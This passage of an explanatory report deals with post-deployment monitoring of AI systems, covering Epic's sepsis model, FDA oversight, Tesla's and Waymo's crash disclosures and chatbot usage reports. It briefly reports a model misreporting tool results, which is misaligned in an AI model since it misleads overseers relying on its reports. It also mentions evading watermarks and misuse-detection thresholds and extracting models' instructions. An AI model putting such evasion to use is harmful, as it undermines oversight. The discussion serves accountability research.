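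But the favouring happens in the software that picks each token, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave that step out. A developer can instead train the pattern into the model's parameters, though further training may weaken it. Bengio and colleagues add that people can remove or forge watermarks and similar marks fairly easily. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a text didn't come from the model. Even an intact one shows only which model probably wrote the text, not whether the text was right or what anyone did with it.

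Provenance tests check whether one model was derived from another by comparing their parameters or their answers to carefully chosen questions. A close match can show that a company's chatbot is a modified copy of an open-weight model, which helps researchers follow how models spread. The tester needs access to the suspected copy, so the test can't find one that an insurer uses only inside its claims department.

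Download counts are the easiest of these figures to collect and probably the easiest to misread. A hospital group might download a model once and use it on a million patients, while an automated testing system might download it 1,000 times without using it on any patients. The official count also misses copies that people pass on, and it doesn't fall when people stop using the model. Dividing failures by downloads therefore doesn't give a failure rate, though download counts can suggest which models are popular enough to be worth studying.

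### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have the longest record of using models that one party builds while another holds the data on outcomes. The best-known case is a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs and plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic health record software that many US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

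In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on the university's own patients. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The team used the AUROC to measure how well the scores ranked patients. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

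With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its alarms were correct, and many of those were of little use because doctors had already acted. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alarms.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. What counts as a case of a disease is partly a choice, so a developer and a deployer can both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether a model works.

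How well a model appears to work depends just as much on when its predictions are made. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study, of 77,000 patients. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for tests and antibiotics. A developer that used scores from the whole stay would have concluded that the model was good, even though it gave nurses almost no useful early warning.

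Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Ordinary software monitoring would not have revealed any of this, because someone had to compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For a fair comparison, they set the alarm at each site to catch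 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. The alarm settings differed even more, and no single default would have suited all four sites. Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases with Emory's setting of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's.

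The speed of a hospital's laboratory also mattered. Epic advises against relying on a score from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The model had no reliable prediction for these patients, so the study left them out of the results above.

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 had the new one in live use. Wong and colleagues don't explain why. Some organisations may have lacked the staff to train and test a new model, and others may have already been ignoring the old one's alarms.

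A system in live use can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alarm may prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. An alarm can also lead to treatment early enough to prevent organ damage, and the records may then count it as false. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so the first effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

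### What device makers do now

A hospital may not know for days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis, because staff have to code or review the records first. *Validation is not enough* lists signals that a maker or hospital can track in the meantime, such as missing or delayed data, how often alarms go off and how quickly staff respond. These signals can reveal a broken connection to the laboratory within hours, but they can't show whether the alarms are right.

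*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends that makers decide in advance which measures to track, for which groups of patients, how many cases they need and how often to check them. It suggests monthly reviews for routine use and closer checks after an update. In practice, monitoring is often much more limited. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that most monitoring of AI in radiology still relies on people going back over small samples of labelled scans. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for monitoring after release. Companies can monitor a product without a formal plan, so the share of models that are monitored at all is probably higher.

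Evidence of benefit to patients is even scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three devices were tested on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

Makers have better tools for controlling their own updates. The FDA can approve a change control plan along with a device, which lets the maker release certain kinds of update later without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on a fixed set of test cases. This protects well against regression, but it does not show that the software works at a hospital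 with different scanners or patients.

### How many hospitals check

In a 2024 national survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which calculates risks such as a patient's risk of sepsis. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents did not know.

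Those figures probably overstate how much evaluation and monitoring hospitals do. Hospitals reported on their own practice, usually through the head of information technology, and about half of those surveyed did not respond. A single check a month after launch would count as "evaluation or monitoring". Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients, although their patients may well be the least like those in the training data.

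Generative AI has spread through US hospitals faster than the practice of checking it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024. Hospitals that carefully evaluated their predictive models were more likely to be planning to adopt generative AI within a year than to be using it already, so the first adopters were not always the best prepared. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the share of hospitals using generative AI had reached 77% by 2025. The most common use was turning recorded doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes.

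Some tools can help hospitals with monitoring. In May 2024, Epic released a free one that automates the slowest part of the work, collecting the data and putting them into a common format, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). It also breaks down results by patient group. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* notes that it could not check generative AI at launch. Peter Embi's team at Vanderbilt built another system, which tracks models' accuracy and fairness in real time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, finds that direct evidence on live monitoring remains limited, so it is hard to say which of these tools catches problems early enough to matter.

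### The FDA asks for advice

The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many AI devices are tested on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. It asked companies, hospitals and the public what they measure after release, where the data come from, how they divide the work between experts and software, and what makes them investigate further. It was particularly interested in methods already in use on a large scale. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025.

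The request was explicitly not a proposal for new rules, and as of early December 2026 the FDA does not appear to have turned the answers into guidance. Its next major document on the subject, a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that FDA (2026) announced on 18 August, isn't guidance either. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that makers may need to monitor both their own product and the general-purpose model it is built on.

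According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could get useful devices to patients sooner, but the approach makes sense only if the monitoring takes place and someone can withdraw a device that fails. The figures for makers and hospitals give little reason to assume either.

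RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by November, with conflicting advice. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a mistake would be, but warned that badly designed rules could delay patients' access. In December, Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reported that the FDA had commissioned ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to provide a system for tracking AI devices in use. More than 1,600 AI devices are authorised and there is no central way to follow them, so the system may do more than another round of comments, provided that hospitals supply the outcome data.

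### Who should monitor

The best argument for having the deployer monitor the system is that it has data on patient outcomes. Michigan Medicine could test Epic's sepsis model because it knew which patients had developed sepsis and when their doctors had first suspected it. A hospital also knows when it has bought a new scanner or changed its staffing, and it can raise the alarm threshold or switch the software off the same day.

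But most deployers are too small to do this alone. Suppose a hospital treats 40 patients with sepsis a year and its model catches 60% of them. With one year's data, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not reliably tell a real fall to 50% from chance. Fifty such hospitals would together have 2,000 cases, which would reduce the margin to about two points. The developer is the obvious one to combine the data, because it has a relationship with all fifty and knows which version each one runs.

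A combined figure, by contrast, can hide a failure at a single hospital. If the model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 20% at one of the fifty hospitals, the average would drop by only 0.8 percentage points. But the number of cases caught at that hospital would fall from 24 to 8, which anyone who counted would notice. Both the combined and the local counts are necessary, and neither the developer nor the hospital can produce both without the other.

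Developers and hospitals also both have conflicts of interest. A developer wants its product to look good and can choose a favourable definition of success without saying anything false. A hospital may not want a record showing that it relied on a bad model. An independent body that holds the combined figures would help with both problems. Price argues that such a system should also collect good results, so that hospitals can learn from whoever uses a model best.

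Many makers of generative AI medical devices build on another company's general-purpose model and know little about its training data or design, so they struggle to tell where an error came from, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, if a note-writing tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the hospital can see that the note is wrong, and the tool's maker can check whether the recording reached the model intact. The model's developer knows whether it changed the model that week, but may not know that the request came from a hospital.

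A sensible division of the work would have the hospital count errors and outcomes, the tool's maker compare them across hospitals and versions, and the model's developer announce changes and investigate faults that appear in several products. The toolmakers should probably pay most of the cost, since they sell the product and a rural hospital can't hire a statistician for each tool it buys.

### Terms that let results flow back

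None of this happens unless the parties agree to it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using purchase contracts to settle who monitors what, in addition to the duties EU law places on each side. The parties should first agree on what counts as a right answer. If Epic and Michigan had agreed on a definition of sepsis beforehand, their dispute could have been about the model rather than the definition. The contract should also require the hospital to record the model version, the score, what staff did next and the eventual outcome.

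The hospital can share results without handing over patient records. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system avoided this problem by running the same analysis on its own data and sharing only the results. A monthly report could contain just four numbers for each version: ill patients flagged, ill patients missed, other patients flagged and other patients not flagged. From these, the developer can calculate sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that were correct. The contract should also set a minimum size for any group in the report.

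The developer should also announce a new version before installing it, and the hospital should report a new laboratory system or alarm setting. Otherwise, neither can explain a sudden drop in performance. A contract can also require the old version to keep calculating scores after an update, without anyone acting on them. All four health systems did this with Epic's first version, which let Wong and colleagues compare the two versions on the same patients.

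Deployers will be more willing to send results if the contract lets the developer use them only to find and fix faults, and requires separate permission for training or advertising. The developer should give them something in return, such as a comparison with similar hospitals. Deployers also need the right to publish what they find and report it to a regulator. If Michigan's contract had forbidden publication, other hospitals would have had to discover the same weaknesses themselves.

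Similar terms would work for a language model behind an API. Each response can carry an identifier, which the insurer could send back weeks later, marked "right" or "wrong", once its claims staff had ruled. The developer could match that verdict to the model version and the server that handled the request, even if it had kept none of the text. During the misrouting fault of 2025, enough of these verdicts would have shown that wrong answers were coming disproportionately from one group of servers. An open-weight model often comes with no contract beyond a public licence, and the developer learns how the model performed only if a deployer chooses to report it.

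## Developers' trade secrets as a reason not to share

A developer that collects results from many deployers may hold the only full record of how its product performs. Developers often tell outsiders who ask to see that record that it contains trade secrets. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers of general-purpose models gather information about what happens after release but generally don't share it, even as totals. They list trade secrets among the obstacles, along with the legal or market scrutiny that disclosure could bring. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is the real reason, because a company that fears bad publicity can also call its data secret.

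### What the law protects

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection can last indefinitely, but it doesn't stop a rival from working out the same thing independently. A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright protects the wording of a document but not the facts in it, so a developer could stop someone from reprinting its monitoring report but not from repeating that its model gets 2% of answers wrong. Privacy law protects the people the data describe, so a developer willing to publish a log still has duties to the users who appear in it.

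US regulators use a broader term, confidential business information, for material that companies submit and want to keep from the public. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts trade secrets and other confidential commercial or financial information. Ford cited this exemption when it asked the car-safety regulator to keep Ford's internal procedures private. A company's description of a crash can qualify for the exemption even if it contains no trade secret.

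The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a ruling on the exemption in a case where a man had requested records about the government's oversight of the carmaker Tesla. The court sided with the government because Tesla customarily kept the information private, the agency had promised to keep it private, and a Tesla engineer had linked each category of information to a specific harm. News stories and leaks about similar matters did not change the outcome, because the man could not show that anyone had officially released the same information.

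Under this test, the court considers how the company treats the information and whether release would harm the company, but not how much the public would gain. A court can therefore rightly let a company keep information secret even when it would help people judge whether a product is safe.

### What a rival or an attacker could use

The argument for withholding monitoring data has three premises: the data are valuable because they are secret, publishing them would give that value to rivals or attackers, and any partial release that informed the public would do the same damage. These premises are more plausible for some kinds of data than for others.

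| Data | What a rival or attacker could do with them | Strength of the claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Quote them in advertising | Weak |
| Usage volumes | Estimate revenue and spot growing markets | Moderate, but fades within months |
| Detection methods | Copy a costly filter or learn how to get past it | Strong for exact rules, weak for results |
| Standing instructions | Imitate the product's behaviour | Moderate until users extract them |
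| Reasoning traces | Train another model to imitate them | Strong in bulk, weak for a few examples |
| Raw logs | Learn what customers want and train on the responses | Strong, though many of the secrets belong to customers |

OpenAI has published some of GPT-5.4's failure rates, including how often it misreported a tool's results. A rival learns nothing from that rate about how to build a better model. It could put the rate in an advertisement, though, and OpenAI might lose customers. Keeping failure rates secret can therefore be worth a lot of money, but only because customers don't know something true about the product they are paying for.

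A better objection is that publication penalises the developers that look hardest for failures, because a company with weaker graders will report fewer failures for an equally bad model. This is a good reason for developers to agree on definitions and publish their graders' catch rates alongside the failure figures, rather than publish nothing.

The claim is much stronger for the exact rules a developer uses to detect misuse. Suppose a developer suspends any account that has ten requests refused within an hour. An attacker who knows this will stop at nine. The developer would reveal far less by reporting that the rule catches 60% of known attackers and suspends one innocent account in 1,000.

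A model's standing instructions are harder to keep secret because users can sometimes get the model to repeat them. Developers may also have good reason to reveal them. Anthropic disclosed the word limits in Claude Code's instructions when it explained the faults of spring 2026.

A rival could use a large collection of reasoning traces to train a competing model cheaply, but the few traces needed to explain one serious failure would be almost useless for training. So for most of these kinds of data, the developer could publish something informative without giving away what is valuable. Self-driving cars are the best test of this, because companies with similar products have made opposite choices about what to publish.

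### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver pays attention.

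A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash involved a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must also report many lesser automated-driving crashes monthly, including any likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. The 2025 amendment removed an earlier one-day deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

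NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to treat three fields as confidential:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant to handle, such as certain roads or weather
- the narrative, a written account of what happened

NHTSA does not accept confidentiality claims for the other fields, because police and existing crash databases already make that kind of information widely available. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it considers confidential. NHTSA wants these requests to be narrow and does not promise to grant them. But under its regulations, a properly filed request keeps the material confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides.

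An outside engineer would probably want these three fields most. The version could show whether crashes became more common after an update, and the narrative is often the only way to tell whether the automated car caused the crash. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports supported continuing the programme but objected that companies can redact critical details.

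The order seems likely to last. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026), NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years. The law firm Sidley notes that the agency's 2026 agenda also includes a proposed rule that would turn most of the order into a regulation.

### Tesla's redactions

Tesla reports crashes of its robotaxis, which are driverless taxis still being tested, and of customers' cars using its driver-assistance products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It now treats the two kinds of crashes differently.

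For most of a year, Tesla marked the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated vehicles did this. In May 2026, Tesla refiled the reports with all 17 narratives public, apparently without explaining why.

The narratives changed what readers could conclude from the count. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In five, the automated system drove the car into something, such as a metal chain or an electrical pole. Two more happened after a remote operator had taken over from the stuck system. One operator drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade. The remaining three involved a dog, a car reversing the wrong way and a punctured tyre. Each kind of crash calls for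 a different remedy, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have used the redacted reports to tell them apart.

Tesla has not made the same change for customers' cars. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla still redacted all three fields in virtually all of its driver-assistance reports in September 2026. These reports cover nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. The same month, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla had redacted.

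In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about data on eight crashes, Tesla said the material would show rivals what its software can do, which data its cars record and transmit, and how its staff investigate crashes. According to The Drive, Tesla also argued in court that competitors might draw "speculative conclusions" from preliminary findings and use them to promote their own products.

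The letter's reasons are plausible for detailed engineering records, but much less so for a paragraph saying that a truck ran into a car at a stop sign. Without the narratives, readers could easily blame Tesla for crashes that other drivers caused, so the fear of flawed conclusions is, if anything, a reason to publish them. Tesla's driver-assistance narratives may contain more technical detail than the robotaxi ones, but the brackets exist for withholding such detail, and other carmakers publish their narratives.

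The Washington Post sued NHTSA for its records on cars with driver assistance, and on 25 March 2026 a federal judge largely sided with Tesla, ruling that the agency could withhold the company's version data and narratives. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge expected disclosure to cause competitive harm. However, the judge found that NHTSA had not proved such harm for data on whether Teslas were operating within the conditions they were designed for, and that it had improperly withheld other carmakers' information.

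FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* explains that confidentiality depends on how the company itself customarily treats the information, not on how the rest of the industry treats it. The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had usually granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, because Tesla had come to rely on this. A company can therefore strengthen its legal claim to secrecy by always claiming it, but doing so doesn't show that a rival would learn anything useful from the information.

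Tesla's disclosure remained mixed in late 2026. The narrative of a September robotaxi crash in Dallas is public, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger reported seeking medical care. But in November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new Cybercab contained no information.

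### Why a crash count is not a rate

Even complete narratives would not show how often Teslas crash, because the order requires companies to report crashes but not how many miles their fleets drive.

Tesla's 85% share of driver-assistance crash reports is hard to interpret without knowing its share of assisted miles. If its cars drove half of the industry's assisted miles, they would have about 5.7 times as many reported crashes per mile as everyone else's. If they drove 95% of those miles, their rate would be less than a third of everyone else's. Lambert thinks Tesla probably does have the most assisted miles and so doesn't treat the high count as proof of a problem. A company must also learn of a crash before it can report it, so a maker whose cars send back data automatically may report crashes of a kind that other makers would miss.

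Even when the mileage is known, the comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put Tesla's robotaxi crash rate at 3.5 times, four times or nearly nine times the human rate. All three figures imply about one robotaxi crash per 57,000 miles, but they assume one human crash per 200,000, 229,000 or 500,000 miles, depending on whether minor and unreported collisions count. People seldom report a passing bicycle clipping their mirror, but one of Tesla's 17 reports describes a pedicab doing so.

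A company's own crash rate can also be misleading. Fortune (2026) cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using Autopilot. Drivers may use Autopilot mostly where driving is easy, so the figure can't fairly be compared with a crash rate for all driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA of serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data.

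### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes detailed crash narratives and its mileage in each city. It provides data files so that researchers can reproduce its results or do their own work (Waymo, 2025). The company also has a commercial motive to share this data, since people are more likely to ride in a driverless car if they believe it is safe.

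Waymo (2026) compared its cars' crash rates over 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026, with those of people driving in the same five areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. The comparison counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, so it doesn't depend on Waymo's judgement of blame.

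The figure for serious injuries is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo estimates that it had 47 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of about 50. Even if the human rate is exactly right, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though Waymo's record would be impressive at either end of that range.

Waymo's record is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers at the national rate would have had only two or three deaths over Waymo's 220 million. Analysts in Quartz (2026) cited two limits of the data: catastrophic crashes are rare, and Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance. Using human crash rates from the same areas partly addresses the second limit, but the results may not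 carry over to country roads or snow. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates considered an earlier edition of the data incomplete.

Waymo's very minor crashes, like Tesla's, are hard to compare with those of human drivers. In 43% of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and Waymo acknowledges that there is no reliable figure for how often human drivers have such collisions. Crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags allow a fairer comparison because people are more likely to report them.

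Insurance claims provide a further check because they come from people seeking compensation rather than from Waymo's own reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. The research is not fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

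Critics can make these objections because Waymo published its miles and methods. They can also compare its crashes with its reports to NHTSA, though they mostly have to trust its mileage figures. By contrast, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used only the federal reports. It acknowledges that this allowed it to include every company but not to estimate crash rates, so it could compare only the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen while turning.

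Waymo's example shows that a company can publish failure rates and the mileage behind them while competing in the same market as Tesla. It is weaker evidence that disclosure is harmless for every company. Publishing attracts customers to a company with good results but would drive them away from one with bad results, so voluntary publication will tend to come from the safest companies.

### Ways to share part of the data

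Redaction keeps the record public and removes only the sensitive words. Most of Tesla's robotaxi narratives would have needed few redactions or none. But the company chooses what to hide, and readers can't tell whether a missing sentence described a secret sensor or an embarrassing mistake. Redaction can also fail to hide much. Lambert's team matched some of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news, using the city, month, speed and time that were still visible.

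Delaying publication protects trade secrets that lose their value quickly. A rival would gain little from last year's usage figures or the name of a retired software version. But delay also keeps information from the people at risk. Tesla's narratives from July 2025 came out about ten months later, too late for anyone deciding that autumn whether to ride in one of its robotaxis. Delay also doesn't help when a secret stays useful, as with a misuse filter that a developer keeps for years.

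Aggregation works well for failure rates and usage data. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that developers of general-purpose models share aggregated data with both the public and trusted third parties. Aggregation is meant to hide individual cases, but it also hides their causes. A table of Tesla's crashes would not have distinguished the two that happened under remote control from other collisions with fixed objects. The developer also chooses the categories, so it can combine a bad result with several good ones.

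A developer can give a regulator full data without making it public. NHTSA receives Tesla's narratives without redactions, and in 2025 it asked how many robotaxis the company was running. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla responded in meetings but no public version of its answer was available. A regulator can also require data in return for permission. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to operate a robotaxi without manual controls on condition that it keep reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

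This arrangement protects secrets well, but the public can't check whether the regulator noticed a problem or acted on it. Companies may also worry that a court will release what they submit. In 2008, a US appeals court ruled that the government could not withhold key data on major car accidents (Automotive Fleet, *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public*, 2008). Fear of release could make companies share less voluntarily. It matters much less for reports the law requires, because companies risk a fine if they withhold them.

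An independent body can hold the full data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings. To study a language model, the body could run its own graders on a random sample of the developer's logs, check how many failures the graders miss, and report a failure rate without revealing the logs or the developer's detection rules. The public would get a figure that the developer did not calculate, but would still have to trust that the body had enough access and independence. Both may be lacking if the developer pays for the work, selects the sample or can veto publication.

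## What developers share with the public, researchers and one another

Waymo publishes data on both its cars' crashes and the miles they drive. Developers of general-purpose language models have mostly published usage data, the equivalent of miles driven, which covers how many people use their chatbots and for what. They have published much less about how often the answers are wrong or harmful. Some outside researchers see more than the public does, and rival developers exchange some information privately.

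### Reports on how people use chatbots

Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Language models classify the conversations, so staff don't have to read them. Editions before March 2026 each covered about a week. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. There were a million of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

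For its June edition, still the latest in mid-November, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. In its chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

How closely people supervise the model depends on the product. In the chat app and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A user who sends only one prompt never corrects the model, so the developer has less evidence that something went wrong.

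Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 people about work and linked their answers to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women, so the results may not hold for workers in general.

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is older but larger in scope. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. Nobody on the research team read them. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal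 reflection.

People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9% would be about 50 million a day. The true share may be higher, because the study excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet. The study also excluded business accounts, people who had not logged in, and anyone who gave their age as under 18.

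OpenAI now updates this kind of data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Anyone can download and reuse the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI releases after a delay and protects with methods that include differential privacy. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) added figures for individual countries. Requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

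These reports help with monitoring by providing usage counts, which are needed along with failure counts to calculate failure rates. But a report that millions of people ask ChatGPT for practical guidance doesn't show how often the guidance was right.

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge from transcripts how successful Claude had been. Tasks that would take a person several hours had lower completion rates than shorter ones, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. These judgements are useful for comparing tasks, but a model that doesn't recognise its own mistake will count the task as a success.

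In April 2026, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed what 13 developers had made public. It concluded that people outside the companies had more information about usage than ever but did not know how often harms and serious incidents occurred. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Two months later, OpenAI published rates for 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT, so the conclusion is now slightly too strong for that company.

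### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

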